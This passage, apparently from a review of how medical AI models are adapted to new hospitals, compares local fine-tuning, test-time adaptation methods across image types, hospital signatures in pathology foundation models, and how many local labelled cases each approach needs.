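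The researchers also trained a network from scratch for each trust, using all of its training data. These local networks had a higher AUROC than the average for the fine-tuned networks at Oxford (0.878), Portsmouth (0.902) and Birmingham (0.893), but a lower one at Bedfordshire (0.902), which had by far the fewest patients. The local networks had the advantage of twice as much local data, but the results suggest that borrowed weights help most where local data are scarce. A network trained on data from all four trusts scored below the average for the unchanged networks at three of them and about the same at Birmingham. This gives some support to local training, although people who favour one broad model would train it on far more than four sources.

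### Fine-tuned imaging models at outside hospitals

In Guangzhou, fine-tuning raised the knee model's accuracy across the five grades from 66.1% to 80.0%. The AUROC for separating grades 2 to 4 from grades 0 and 1 rose only from 0.981 to 0.984, so the original model could already recognise established arthritis, and local training mostly helped it tell neighbouring grades apart. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues also reset the cut-points between grades using local images. They did not test the original weights with new cut-points, so part of the 14-point gain may have come from the new cut-points. The new weights did contribute, because the average AUROC over the five grades, which cut-points cannot affect, rose from 0.895 to 0.946. The images were probably easier to grade than a clinic's usual ones, since the team discarded 867 of the 3,162 X-rays because two readers disagreed on them.

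Local training can help even after very broad training. Khan, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large-Scale Public Data for Artificial Intelligence-Driven Chest X-Ray Analysis…*, trained networks on 894,373 chest X-rays from 17 public collections and tested them on 3,031 from a Korean hospital. They then fine-tuned on nine tenths of the Korean images and tested on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every image had served as a test. These are the results for their best network, with the same thresholds before and after:

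| Finding | Local cases | Sensitivity, before → after | Specificity, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 318 | 0.08 → 0.88 | 0.95 → 0.98 |
| Pneumothorax | 1,312 | 0.84 → 0.97 | 0.91 → 0.96 |
| Pleural effusion | 422 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.91 |
| Pneumonia | 10 | 0.40 → 0.00 | 0.76 → 1.00 |

Sensitivity and specificity both rose for the first three findings. A lower threshold can raise sensitivity but not specificity, so the network must have become better at distinguishing patients who have a finding from those who don't. With only ten local cases of pneumonia, the fine-tuned network stopped detecting it altogether. In the Korean set, 43% of the images show a collapsed lung, far more than in an ordinary mix of patients, and some of the gains may depend on this.

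Hospitals can get some labels with almost no effort. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-guided deep learning for gestational age prediction using fetal brain MRI*, trained a model on scans from Stanford to estimate gestational age, which a hospital can usually look up in the mother's notes. They tested it at three other US hospitals and one in Turkey, fine-tuning on 20% of each hospital's scans and testing on the rest. Before fine-tuning, the version that uses one slice from each direction had an average error of 9.2 to 16.0 days, depending on the hospital. Fine-tuning reduced this by 0.7 to 4.1 days. A version that uses three slices started with average errors of 10.3 to 21.0 days and improved by 0.5 to 4.6 days.

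The final errors were 8.4 to 12.9 days with the better version at each hospital, compared with 6.7 days at Stanford. But the hospitals had only 25 to 189 scans each, so 20% was 5 to 38 scans. The study is closer to few-shot adaptation than to training on a large local archive. Shen and colleagues did not test whether adding a constant number of days would have done as well.

A hospital can fine-tune on a larger archive without new labels by using its existing radiology reports. Kartika, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation of 3D Abdominal Vision-Language Model…*, continued the image–text training of Merlin, the Stanford CT model, on 2,124 existing scans and their reports from a hospital in Taiwan. They used liver cancer diagnoses only for validation and testing. On 676 scans from other patients, the AUROC for liver cancer was 0.65 with Merlin unchanged, 0.79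 after a LoRA-style update of about 1% of the weights, and 0.82 after full fine-tuning. The adapted models' scores are the best results from four starting values for the temperature. With the customary value of 0.07, they were 0.75 and 0.77.

These figures replace higher ones the team published earlier. Scans of patients with liver cancer differed from the others in their number of slices, and the team had padded every scan to a fixed depth with blank slices, as Merlin's developers did. A model could therefore predict the diagnosis from the amount of padding. Testing on the hospital's own patients could not reveal this shortcut, because the test scans had the same pattern. The team fixed the problem by cropping the scans around the liver and stretching them to the same depth. Since Merlin was not trained on scans prepared this way, 0.65 may underestimate the unchanged model's performance.

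*Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis (2025)*, a review, concludes that full fine-tuning often gives the best results when labelled data and computing power are plentiful. Another review, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis (2026)*, finds that its advantage over lighter changes depends on the task and the data. In one comparison cited there, a fully fine-tuned model and a frozen model with a new linear head did about equally well on local data, but the frozen model did better on an outside dataset. A hospital that wants the model only for its own patients may accept that loss, though it could matter if the hospital buys a new scanner.

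### Missing and additional variables

Training on local data did not help in a study at Mount Sinai in New York. In *A deep learning approach for predicting severity of COVID-19 patients*, Singh, Kamaleswaran and colleagues (2021) trained a model on roughly 7,000 patients from three other health systems to predict severe illness and death from age and nine blood markers. Its AUROC for death was 0.85 on later patients from those systems and 0.74 at Mount Sinai. The researchers then retrained it with up to 1,600 of Mount Sinai's earlier patients included, but its performance on later patients there did not improve.

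The researchers concluded that the local records contained nothing the model had not already learned. They attributed the lower score to gaps in Mount Sinai's records, which all lacked two of the nine markers, the percentages of lymphocytes and eosinophils (both white blood cells). More patients with the same gaps could not supply that information. The result is weaker evidence against fine-tuning itself, because the researchers mixed the local patients into a training set where they made up less than a fifth of the total.

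A hospital may also have variables that the source data lacked. In *PANCDetect*, Jin, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a model on US insurance claims to predict pancreatic cancer at least six months before diagnosis. Its AUROC on University of Michigan records was 0.711 before fine-tuning there and 0.927 after, but the fine-tuned model also used laboratory results, which the claims did not include. The researchers did not report results for either change alone, so it is not known how much of the rise came from local training. In practice a hospital would want both changes, and only a locally trained model can use the additional data.

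### Keeping many local versions running

Local versions require money and staff time. Somebody has to assemble the records, make sure no patient has scans in both the training and test sets, choose the settings and look for shortcuts like the one in Taiwan. They have to repeat this work when the hospital replaces a scanner or the vendor releases a new model. Ten hospitals that each fine-tune three models have 30 versions to maintain, and when one hospital finds a fault, the others have to check their own versions for it. Regulators may also treat a changed model as a new one. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. Kartika and colleagues used a single graphics card, with 48 GB of memory for full fine-tuning and 28 GB for the lighter method.

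Sun and colleagues reply that hospitals can share the procedure instead of the weights. At every hospital, their tool follows the same steps: it checks the format of the records, takes labels from the discharge codes, trains the models and tests them against minimum requirements. A hospital department can switch on a model only if the model meets the acceptance criteria there. Service engineers run the tool from a command line, so the hospital does not need its own research team.

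The nine models performed almost as well in live use as on past records, with an average AUROC at discharge of 0.942 compared with 0.948. However, one delirium model's AUROC for predictions on the day of admission fell from 0.853 to 0.809, so each version still needs monitoring. Sun and colleagues had not yet measured whether patient outcomes improved. Staff at one hospital gave feedback on 134 kidney alerts, finding 34% useful and judging 28% to be false alarms. They already knew about the risk in the other 38%.

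This reply is more convincing for health records than for imaging, because discharge codes accumulate without extra work and tumour outlines do not. Hospitals could also share the work through federated learning, in which they train one model together without pooling their records, but they would have to coordinate. Yang and colleagues suggest spreading the work over time. A hospital can start with the unchanged model, which was the only option at the beginning of the pandemic, and adjust or fine-tune it gradually as local cases accumulate.

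## How results differ between kinds of medical image

A method that adapts a model well to one kind of image can fail on another. In December 2025, Yu and colleagues released MedSeg-TTA, a benchmark of twenty methods on seven kinds of image. One method, SmaRT, had the second-highest Dice score on CT, MRI, ultrasound, skin images and chest X-rays, but the lowest on tissue slides.

### Twenty methods on seven kinds of image

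For each kind of image, Yu and colleagues trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, on one public collection (the source) and used it to outline the same structure in another (the target). They then tested four families of five methods each for improving the outlines without target labels. The first family changes the look of the image, the second aligns the network's internal features with the source's, the third adjusts the network using its own outputs, as Tent does, and the fourth uses prior knowledge such as an organ's usual shape. The table gives the best family's published average and the number of individual methods that beat the unadapted network.

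| Image and structure | Dice at source | Dice at target, unadapted | Best family | Methods that raised Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound, thyroid nodules | 0.722 | 0.481 | 0.578 (prior knowledge) | 19 of 20 |
| CT, liver | 0.895 | 0.660 | 0.724 (outputs) | 20 of 20 |
| MRI, brain tumours | 0.705 | 0.595 | 0.641 (image) | 18 of 20 |
| Skin images, melanoma | 0.928 | 0.853 | 0.867 (image) | 9 of 20 |
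| Eye photographs | 0.955 | 0.895 | 0.908 (image) | 16 of 20 |
| Chest X-ray, lungs | 0.956 | 0.909 | 0.931 (image) | 18 of 20 |
| Tissue slides, bowel glands | 0.836 | 0.803 | 0.811 (image) | 6 of 20 |

Even the best family recovered only part of the loss, from 19% on skin images to 46% on chest X-rays.

Yu and colleagues found that all four families scored higher than no adaptation when averaged over all seven kinds of image, but some scored lower on particular kinds. On tissue slides, only the family that changes the image beat the unadapted score of 0.803. The output family averaged 0.801, prior knowledge 0.798 and feature alignment 0.793. On skin images, feature alignment lowered the score to 0.840, and prior knowledge scored slightly below the unadapted network.

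The published averages for the output family also omit SmaRT on five kinds of image. Including it raises the family's average from 0.724 to 0.747 on CT and lowers it from 0.801 to 0.788 on tissue slides. When the averages are recalculated from all the individual results, methods that change the image rank first only on eye photographs and tissue slides.

Correcting the image's appearance was still the most consistent approach, and the only one that beat the unadapted network on all seven kinds of image. Brightness, contrast or colour differs between almost any two hospitals, so these methods nearly always have something to correct. They can also leave the network's weights unchanged, in which case a bad outline for one patient does not affect the next. Among the other families, methods that learn from the network's outputs need those outputs to be mostly correct, and methods that use prior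 knowledge need anatomy that varies little.

But much of this steadiness comes from one method, SFDA-FSM, which replaces an image's low frequencies and had the highest Dice score on five of the seven kinds of image. Without it, the family's average would drop below the unadapted score on tissue slides and skin images. On three kinds of image, SFDA-FSM also scored higher at the target hospital than the unadapted network did at its own source hospital, most notably on ultrasound (0.833 compared with 0.722). Removing the difference between two hospitals should not produce a higher score than at the source unless the target images are easier to outline, so somebody should repeat the result before a hospital relies on it.

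Tissue slides had the least room for improvement, because the network's Dice score had fallen by only 0.033 on the new collection. Its errors were also hard to correct without causing others. Before adaptation, it found 94% of the gland tissue, but only 73% of what it marked was gland. With AdaMI and PASS, two of the methods that use prior knowledge, 78% of the marked tissue was gland, but the network found only 87% of the gland tissue, and the Dice score was slightly worse overall. The network was given small square patches in which a gland may be whole or cut off at the edge, so there was no usual size or shape for these methods to rely on. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the methods' failure to differences in staining and scanning.

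According to the paper's text, 13 methods did worse on slides, but its results show 14. Nine of the 14 lost less than 0.015. The 2,208 target patches overlap and come from only 16 slides, so losses that small may not recur on other slides.

### CT, MRI and ultrasound

Su and colleagues list radiation dose in CT, magnetic field strength in MRI and machine settings in ultrasound among the things that differ between sites. CT images also depend on slice thickness and on the reconstruction kernel, a setting that makes the picture sharper or smoother. Yu and colleagues report that all twenty methods improved the Dice score for the liver, but Dice measures area and can be high even when the edge is wrong. They also report HD95, roughly the largest distance between two outlines after leaving out the most extreme 5%. Tent raised Dice on CT from 0.660 to 0.692 but worsened HD95 from 13.9 to 23.1,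 so a surgeon planning where to cut might prefer the unadapted outline.

The CT target set had only 20 patients, all from one French centre. Hospitals have other options for CT, such as local fine-tuning, which improved Merlin in Taiwan. Astra is the CT model nearest to routine use, and radiologists at outside clinical sites used it to draft reports without local fine-tuning.

The benchmark's MRI task was to adapt a brain tumour network to scans of 60 patients from sub-Saharan Africa, where the scanners and patients differed from those in the source data. Eighteen methods raised the average Dice score, but only six improved the outline of the whole tumour. The gains came from the tumour core and the part that lights up with contrast. Yu and colleagues explain that the whole tumour includes swelling with a blurred edge, which varies a lot between centres, and that methods that rely on confident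 pixels tend to shrink the outlined area.

Tent raised the average here from 0.595 to 0.648, but on breast MRI it did worse than no adaptation. In the breast MRI study, Joshi and colleagues ran Tent on one patient at a time, which may explain the difference, but the organ and the scanners were different too. Success on MRI of one part of the body may therefore not carry over to another.

Scanner differences still affect the features that models extract from brain scans, even after broad pretraining. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that classifiers could identify the site from pretrained brain models' features far more often than chance. In one collection, the site that stood apart used a GE scanner with a spiral scanning pattern, while most of the others used Siemens scanners and scanned line by line.

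Ultrasound lost the most accuracy of any image type. The source images came from many brands of probe and the target images from a single device, with different gain and contrast settings. Speckle and acoustic shadows also blur the edges that the network has to find. SFDA-FSM and SmaRT reached 0.833 and 0.796, but no other method scored above 0.654. SFDA-FSM also improved the HD95 on ultrasound by 83%, from 62.8 to 10.7, according to the paper's table, although the text mistakenly describes this change as a worsening.

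A constant corrected fetal head measurements from a handheld probe. This remedy is much simpler, but it applies to a measurement rather than an outline.

### X-rays, mammograms and photographs

In the benchmark, eighteen of the twenty methods improved lung outlines on chest X-rays when a network trained in Shenzhen was applied to images from Montgomery County in the United States. Lungs are relatively easy to outline because they are large and every radiologist defines them the same way. A network that diagnoses pneumonia is also affected by differences between hospitals in labelling habits and disease rates, as the failures in Indiana and the disputed NIH labels showed. None of the twenty methods was designed to learn a new labelling habit, so their success with lungs is little reason to expect better diagnoses. The large gains in diagnosis at the Korean hospital came from fine-tuning on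 its own labelled cases.

The benchmark does not include mammography. The make of machine matters a great deal in mammography, as the Swiss screening programme found, and methods that rely on an even mix of positive and negative cases are a poor fit for screening. The new alarm threshold in the London trial is the adjustment that has come closest to use with patients.

The eye images in Yu and colleagues' benchmark are ordinary colour photographs of the back of the eye. Yu and colleagues mistakenly call them "OCT" (optical coherence tomography), which is a scan that shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about OCT scans.

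The target photographs came from the Middle East and differed from the source photographs in cameras, lighting and patients. Five of the twenty methods had been developed on images that the paper puts in the same category as these photographs. This gave them no advantage, as their average Dice score was 0.900, compared with 0.903 for the other fifteen.

Good outlines do not guarantee good diagnoses in retinal images either. For example, most of the few-shot adapters that Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues tested made diagnosis worse.

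On skin images, 11 of the 20 methods did worse than no adaptation. One feature-alignment method, UDA-MIMA, lowered Dice from 0.853 to 0.791. The target set was 200 images from one device at a hospital in Lisbon. Lighting, colour calibration and skin tone differ between clinics, and hair or glare can cover the edge of a lesion. Yu and colleagues suggest that small, faint lesions lead to wrong pseudo-labels, which the network then learns from. The benchmark used only stored public images, so its results do not show how these methods would work in a clinic.

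### Tissue slides from different laboratories

Pathology laboratories cut tissue into thin sections, stain them and scan them, and each step affects how the image looks. Stain normalization adjusts the colours to a common standard. *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (2026) compares two versions of a bowel tissue collection, one with normalized stains and one without. Pathology models had an average balanced accuracy of 94.0% on the normalized version and 86.9% on the other. Averaging predictions over rotated and flipped copies of each image added only 0.3 points. Like SFDA-FSM's success on slides, these results suggest that correcting colour and contrast is worthwhile.

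Changing the network has helped less with slides. In *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026) tested 16 label-free methods with five networks. They adapted tumour classifiers separately to each of five hospitals in the Camelyon17 collection of lymph node slides, and tissue classifiers to a second bowel collection. In the pooled results, no method raised AUROC by more than 0.001, perhaps because the unadapted networks were already close to perfect. Resetting the batch statistics lowered AUROC by 0.016, and T3A lowered it by 0.134.

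Training on a few tissue slides from other institutions seems to help models adapt to them. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of 14 types of soft tissue tumour, found that even the best models' accuracy fell by 6–10% on slides stained elsewhere. Including a small number of those slides in the classifier's training data made up much of the loss.

These problems affect a field already in clinical use. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* reports that regulators in the United States and the European Union have approved over 100 tools that make predictions from whole slides. This figure does not measure how many hospitals adapt them.

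### Which hospital a slide came from

Most new pathology tools start from a foundation model, a large encoder trained on many unlabelled slides. Its developers hope that the variety of slides will teach it to ignore differences in stains and scanners. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested this on ten models with 2,000 patches of tissue. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features. They then divided the number of these neighbours that shared the patch's cancer type by the number that came from the same hospital. A result above 1 means that the model's features reflect cancer type more than hospital.

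Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's features predicted the hospital with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%. When a nearest-neighbour classifier using this model got the cancer type wrong, the closest misleading patch came from the same hospital as the patch being classified in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

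Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, extended the test to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in every model. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, reports that the hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue. The pneumonia network at Mount Sinai also relied on an association between hospital and diagnosis.

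The PathoROB benchmark uses a new index that runs from 0 to 1, so its values cannot be compared with the earlier ratio. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the range across the 20 models as 0.463 to 0.877. It also reports that models trained on more data tended to score higher, and that combining stain normalization with a correction of the features still left some loss between hospitals.

An average can hide patches for which the hospital still dominates. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, therefore score every patch separately:

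$$\text{margin}=\frac{d_{H}-d_{B}}{d_{H}+d_{B}}$$

For each patch, d_B is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same biology from other hospitals, and d_H is the average distance to the five nearest patches with different biology from its own hospital. If a tumour patch has a d_B of 0.3 to tumour patches elsewhere and a d_H of 0.2 to normal patches at its own hospital, its margin is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.5, or −0.2. The negative margin means that the patch's position reflects its hospital more than its disease.

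On Camelyon slides, the typical patch had a positive margin in 13 of the 20 pathology models, but every model had some patches with negative margins. GenBio-PathFM had the lowest share of patches at or below zero, at 9%, compared with 13% for Virchow2 and 99% for Hibou-L. The hospital could still be identified from every model's features, with a balanced accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs also reached 0.91, so a model's features can reveal the hospital even if it was not trained on slides.

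A model that carries a hospital signature can still be accurate. The hospital can be identified from Virchow2's output 96% of the time, yet the model separates tumour from normal tissue very well. The signature becomes dangerous when a classifier learns from data in which one hospital supplied most of the cancers. Grisi and colleagues built training sets with increasingly strong links between hospital and diagnosis, and models with higher margins lost less accuracy. The rank correlation on Camelyon was 0.88 for hospitals in the training data and 0.64 for new ones, so the margin is a useful warning about shortcuts but a weaker guide to how a model will do at a new hospital.

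Researchers disagree about the robustness of models that encode a whole slide at once. The soft tissue study concludes that one of these, TITAN, is influenced more by biology than by stains and scanners. Grisi and colleagues tested TITAN and three others on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, and only PRISM had a positive typical margin. Both findings could be right, since the 14 tumour types in the soft tissue study may be easier to tell apart than cancerous and benign prostate tissue, but the disagreement is a reason not to trust a robustness result from another organ.

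Using a larger model does not always help. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, compared twelve pathology models and found that medium-sized ones were as resilient as larger ones, or more so. Targeted training looks more promising. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models to ignore differences in staining and scanning, which raised their average PathoROB index from 0.72 to 0.87. The fine-tuning did not include the five Camelyon hospitals, yet it changed how Phikon-v2's features grouped their slides, from by hospital to by whether they contained cancer. The older Phikon improved much less on the same slides, from 0.01 to 0.24.

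The developer does this kind of fine-tuning, so a hospital could benefit without labelling anything. Filiot and colleagues work for Waiv, which released two of the improved models. *Atlas 2* (2026) also reports that its own model is the most robust of those compared, and the company behind it, Aignostics, helped create PathoROB. Independent tests at other hospitals would make both results more convincing. As of mid-2026, pathology models still encode which hospital an image came from, but the best models give this much less weight than the worst, and developers can reduce that weight further.

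### One target site is too few

MedSeg-TTA has one source and one target for each kind of image, so its results cannot separate the effect of image type from the effect of the particular collections used. Dice fell by 0.240 on ultrasound and by 0.033 on tissue slides, but the drop might be much smaller with another pair of ultrasound collections, or much larger with slides from another pair of laboratories. For eye photographs, the target images come from two Middle Eastern collections, but Yu and colleagues merged them into one target.

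To find out whether the kind of image predicts how well a method works, researchers would have to run the same methods on several target sites for each kind and report each site separately. If a method's results varied less between sites with the same kind of image than between kinds, a hospital could choose a method by image type; otherwise, it would have to test each method on its own images. Researchers would also have to test more than one network design, because a method that adjusts batch normalization in a U-Net may do little in a transformer.

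Bahumanya and colleagues have already tested every method on tissue slides at five hospitals, but they pooled the changes in AUROC, so a method that helped at one hospital and harmed at another could appear to do nothing. In breast MRI, MuVi improved the outlines on one US collection and barely changed them on the other, a difference that an average may hide.

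## How many local cases each approach needs

A hospital needs labelled cases to test a method on its own images, even if the method itself requires few or none. Published label counts usually leave out these test cases. A study that reports good results from 20 labels may have used hundreds more to measure performance.

### Three uses of local data

A hospital can adapt a model on unlabelled local images, or use labelled local cases to train or test it. Training and testing need different patients, because a model usually does better on patients it was trained on than on new ones.

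A "zero-label" method needs no local labels for training, but a hospital still needs some to check whether the method worked. In the breast MRI study, Joshi and colleagues knew that Tent had made the model worse only because they had reference outlines for the test patients. A hospital without such outlines could not have calculated the Dice scores that showed the decline.

Labels are also useful for choosing between adapted models. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained more than 80,000 models using ten methods that adapt to unlabelled target images, across 11 transfers between collections of brain MRI, chest X-rays or retinal images. They then tested 13 rules for picking a good model without target labels. The best available models averaged 84.5% balanced accuracy, while those picked by the best rule for each transfer averaged 78.2%. The best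 rule differed between transfers, and identifying it required labels.

The researchers then picked models by their accuracy on a small labelled sample. Using five brain scans, or 1% of the images in the other tasks, gave an average of 74.8%, and using 25 scans, or 5% of the images, gave 79.5%. Labelling even 1% can be a lot of work, since it comes to more than 260 X-rays in the largest collection. The labels used to pick a model also can't be used for its final test, because the model that scores best out of hundreds on 25 scans probably does so partly by luck.

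### MedAdaptAgent

The most direct evidence on how many labels are needed comes from *MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which adapted the same models with different numbers of labelled images. The program it describes uses a language model, GPT-5.2 in most of the experiments, to plan an adaptation. The user supplies a trained model, local images, any available labels and a request in ordinary language. The program inspects the network and rules out methods that cannot affect it, such as a batch-statistics reset for a network without batch normalization. The language model then chooses an experiment, such as Tent, a new head, LoRA or partial fine-tuning, and uses the result to plan the next one.

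A separate set of rules compares each adapted model with the original and keeps the original unless there is enough evidence of improvement. Finally, the program packages the chosen model with its preprocessing and code so that the hospital can run it.

The main study adapted ten U-Nets to new target data. With no labels, the program judged the adapted models by their predictions alone, for example by their confidence and the size of the outlined area. With one label, it used the label only to choose between models it had adapted without labels. With five, it trained on four and checked the result on the fifth, repeating this until each had been held out once. With 20, it trained on some and checked the result on the rest. Gu and colleagues also applied two fixed recipes to every transfer. One trained only the head, and the other also trained the last 40% of the layers (partial fine-tuning).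 The table shows the mean Dice score over the ten transfers, which was 0.483 for the unchanged models.

| Labelled images | MedAdaptAgent | Head only | Partial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.502 | – | – |
| 1 | 0.516 | 0.486 | 0.457 |
| 5 | 0.694 | 0.492 | 0.737 |
| 20 | 0.774 | 0.491 | 0.697 |

A single labelled image helped very little. With one image, the program's gain came entirely from one set of eye photographs, where the Dice score rose from 0.383 to 0.707. Partial fine-tuning on one image gave a worse average result than no adaptation.

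With five labels, the simple recipe beat the program, but it did worse with 20 labels than with five. Most of that drop came from another set of eye photographs, where its score halved from 0.650 to 0.325. On three transfers, its scores with 20 labels match the unchanged model's to three decimal places, so the recipe may have returned the original model. More labels should not normally hurt, and the drop reflects the recipe, or chance, more than the value of labels.

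The labels helped mainly as training data. When Gu and colleagues gave the program 20 labels but did not let it train on them, the mean was 0.527, so training accounts for 0.247 of the total gain of 0.291, or 85%. A hospital that can label 20 images but lacks access to the weights, or permission to change them, would miss most of this improvement.

### Failed models gained most

The averages hide large differences between the ten transfers. These are the program's results for each one, with the weakest starting models first:

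| Images and change | Unchanged | 5 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs, full view → close-up | 0.000 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| Whole heart, CT with different contrast | 0.039 | 0.508 | 0.633 |
| Liver, CT → MRI | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.662 |
| Eye photographs, cropped → close-up | 0.383 | 0.685 | 0.715 |
| Brain tumour, T1 → FLAIR MRI | 0.449 | 0.780 | 0.871 |
| Abdominal organs, CT → MRI | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.928 |
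| Eye photographs, another clinic | 0.744 | 0.785 | 0.838 |
| Heart MRI, Siemens → GE | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.801 |
| Prostate MRI, another hospital | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Heart MRI, 1.5 → 3 tesla | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.842 |

The five models that started below 0.45 accounted for 89% of the total gain at 20 labels. Several of them faced a harder change than a new hospital usually brings, such as a switch from CT to MRI. In the last four rows, which are closest to an ordinary move between hospitals or scanners, the mean rose only from 0.788 to 0.818. The study is good evidence that 20 labels can rescue a failed model, but much weaker evidence that they improve a working one.

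The eye photographs that started at zero are a special case because the source photographs showed the whole back of the eye, while the target ones were close-ups of the optic disc. A new output layer on top of the old features raised the score to 0.657, so those features were already useful for the disc, and the network had been failing mostly because of the change in scale. An engineer could check for a mismatch like this before asking anyone to label images.

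The need for labels also depends on the model. On the same prostate scans, the program kept the original U-Net however many labels it was given, but with 20 labels it raised the scores of three other networks from 0.509–0.573 to 0.802–0.866. All three then scored higher than the U-Net, although they had started well below it.

### Twenty slices from how many patients?

In the scan transfers, a labelled "image" is one slice. A scan can have dozens of slices, so 20 labelled images could come from 20 patients or from one. Gu and colleagues also allowed slices from the same patient to appear in both the labelled and test sets. Neighbouring slices look very similar, so a model can be tested on images that nearly match the ones it trained on. The scores at five and 20 labels are therefore probably higher than they would be on new patients.

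They also drew the labelled slices from a pool chosen to contain the organ. A hospital would have to find such slices first, which is easy for a liver but takes a specialist's attention for a small tumour.

Each result is from a single run, and runs can differ a lot. In the budget study, partial fine-tuning on five labelled slices gave the liver model a Dice score of 0.604. In a separate demonstration, the program also had five labels and chose partial fine-tuning, but the score rose only from 0.117 to 0.256 on the other 401 images. The two experiments divided the images differently and may have used different training settings, but the gap of 0.35 between their final scores is larger than the average gain from 20 labels.

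### Seven deployments of public models

Gu and colleagues also tested MedAdaptAgent on three public models that outline organs in whole 3D scans. Each label here covers a full scan, which takes much longer to outline than a slice. They ran seven deployments and tested each on ten further scans.

Three deployments adapted models from one set of CT scans to another, with five labelled scans each. SegResNet already had a Dice score of 0.951 for the spleen, so the program left it unchanged. SwinUNETR, trained on scans with injected contrast, improved from 0.669 to 0.705 on scans without contrast after a LoRA update. A U-Net scored only 0.386 after the same change in contrast. With five scans, the program produced a much better version of the U-Net, but too few scans were available for checking to confirm the improvement. The measured gain was 0.028, below the required 0.05, so the program rejected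 the new version.

The other four deployments moved the U-Net and SwinUNETR from CT to MRI, once with five labelled scans and once with 20. The unchanged models almost completely failed, with Dice scores of 0.000 and 0.040. Both did better with 20 scans than with five, but neither reached its score on CT without contrast. For the U-Net, the program used 13 of the 20 scans for training and seven for choosing a model. Four language models each planned this adaptation once, and the scores ranged from 0.196 to 0.230, far too low for clinical use.

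In the slice-based study, a U-Net for abdominal organs improved from 0.723 to 0.928 on MRI scans from the same public collection, AMOS. The model and its starting score were different, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, the deployments split their data by whole scan, and their much lower scores suggest that 20 labels may not be enough to adapt a model from CT to MRI.

### Positive cases are the scarce ones

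For classification, Gu and colleagues used 12 labelled images per transfer, or 18 for a task with nine classes. MedAdaptAgent raised the mean AUROC across 13 transfers from 0.810 to 0.837. Training a new head every time raised it slightly more, to 0.846, but both approaches made some models worse. Full fine-tuning on so few images lowered the mean to 0.712.

The gains were again uneven. At one hospital, a vision transformer for lymph node slides rose from 0.703 to 0.911, while a ResNet that started at 0.931 did not change. In a separate test, a model for detecting significant prostate cancer on MRI had an AUROC of 0.708 at its own centre and 0.479 at another. Adapting it with twelve labelled patients left the AUROC near chance, at 0.477 with a new head and 0.501 after partial fine-tuning.

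The researchers drew the twelve labels evenly from each class, which is hard to do for a rare disease because a random sample of patients contains few people who have it. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) likewise uses equal numbers of positive and negative scans. It also draws each sample five times, because the result depends heavily on which scans are chosen. For a rare finding, the number of positive patients is a better measure of how much labelled data an approach needs than the total number of patients.

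### Label savings from pretrained health-record models

Research on health records shows more clearly how far pretraining can reduce the need for labelled cases, because labels are plentiful there. In *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) applied a model that had learned to predict the next event in the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients to data from the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. For each of eight outcomes, such as death in hospital or severe anaemia, they trained a simple classifier on the model's output, using between 2 and 1,024 labelled patients.

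With 128 labels, 64 per class where possible, the adapted model matched the mean AUROC of a conventional local model trained on all the labelled patients, more than a hundred times as many. But the 128 labels cover only one of the three uses of local data. Guo and colleagues first continued the model's pretraining on each hospital's unlabelled records. They also kept the validation set, which they used to choose the head's settings, at its full size of 15% of patients, or roughly 5,700 in Toronto and 6,600 in Boston. The test set was the same size. The researchers assumed that hospitals would have larger labelled sets for evaluation, which is reasonable for blood tests but much less so for tumour outlines.

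Rare outcomes limit the saving even here. Only 92 of the 37,960 Toronto patients developed severely low sodium. The training set held 70% of the patients, so it would have contained about 64 of these cases. For this outcome, training on 128 labels therefore required nearly every positive case in the training set, about 70% of all those in almost five years of records. *PORTER* (2026), which tests another record model with up to 32,768 labels, also fills the sample with negative cases when the positives run out.

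Other record models save fewer labels:

- *FoMoH* (2025) finds that pretrained models beat conventional ones when labels are few, except for conditions with low prevalence. The advantage often shrinks as the number of labels grows from 100 to 100,000.
- In *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction* (2025), a pretrained model scored 0.577 with 100 labels and 0.581 with 1,000 on the C-index, which resembles AUROC but takes account of when events happen. It needed 5,000 labels to reach 0.717 and 20,000 to reach 0.81.
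- *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) reports that transfer between countries helped with predicting disease but was weaker for outcomes that depend on how a hospital is run, such as admission to intensive care.

The Toronto results fit the last of these findings. The conventional local model predicted long hospital stays better than the adapted Stanford model (0.866 compared with 0.839), even though the Stanford model had the higher average across all eight outcomes. A hospital probably needs more local labels when its own practices help determine the outcome being predicted.

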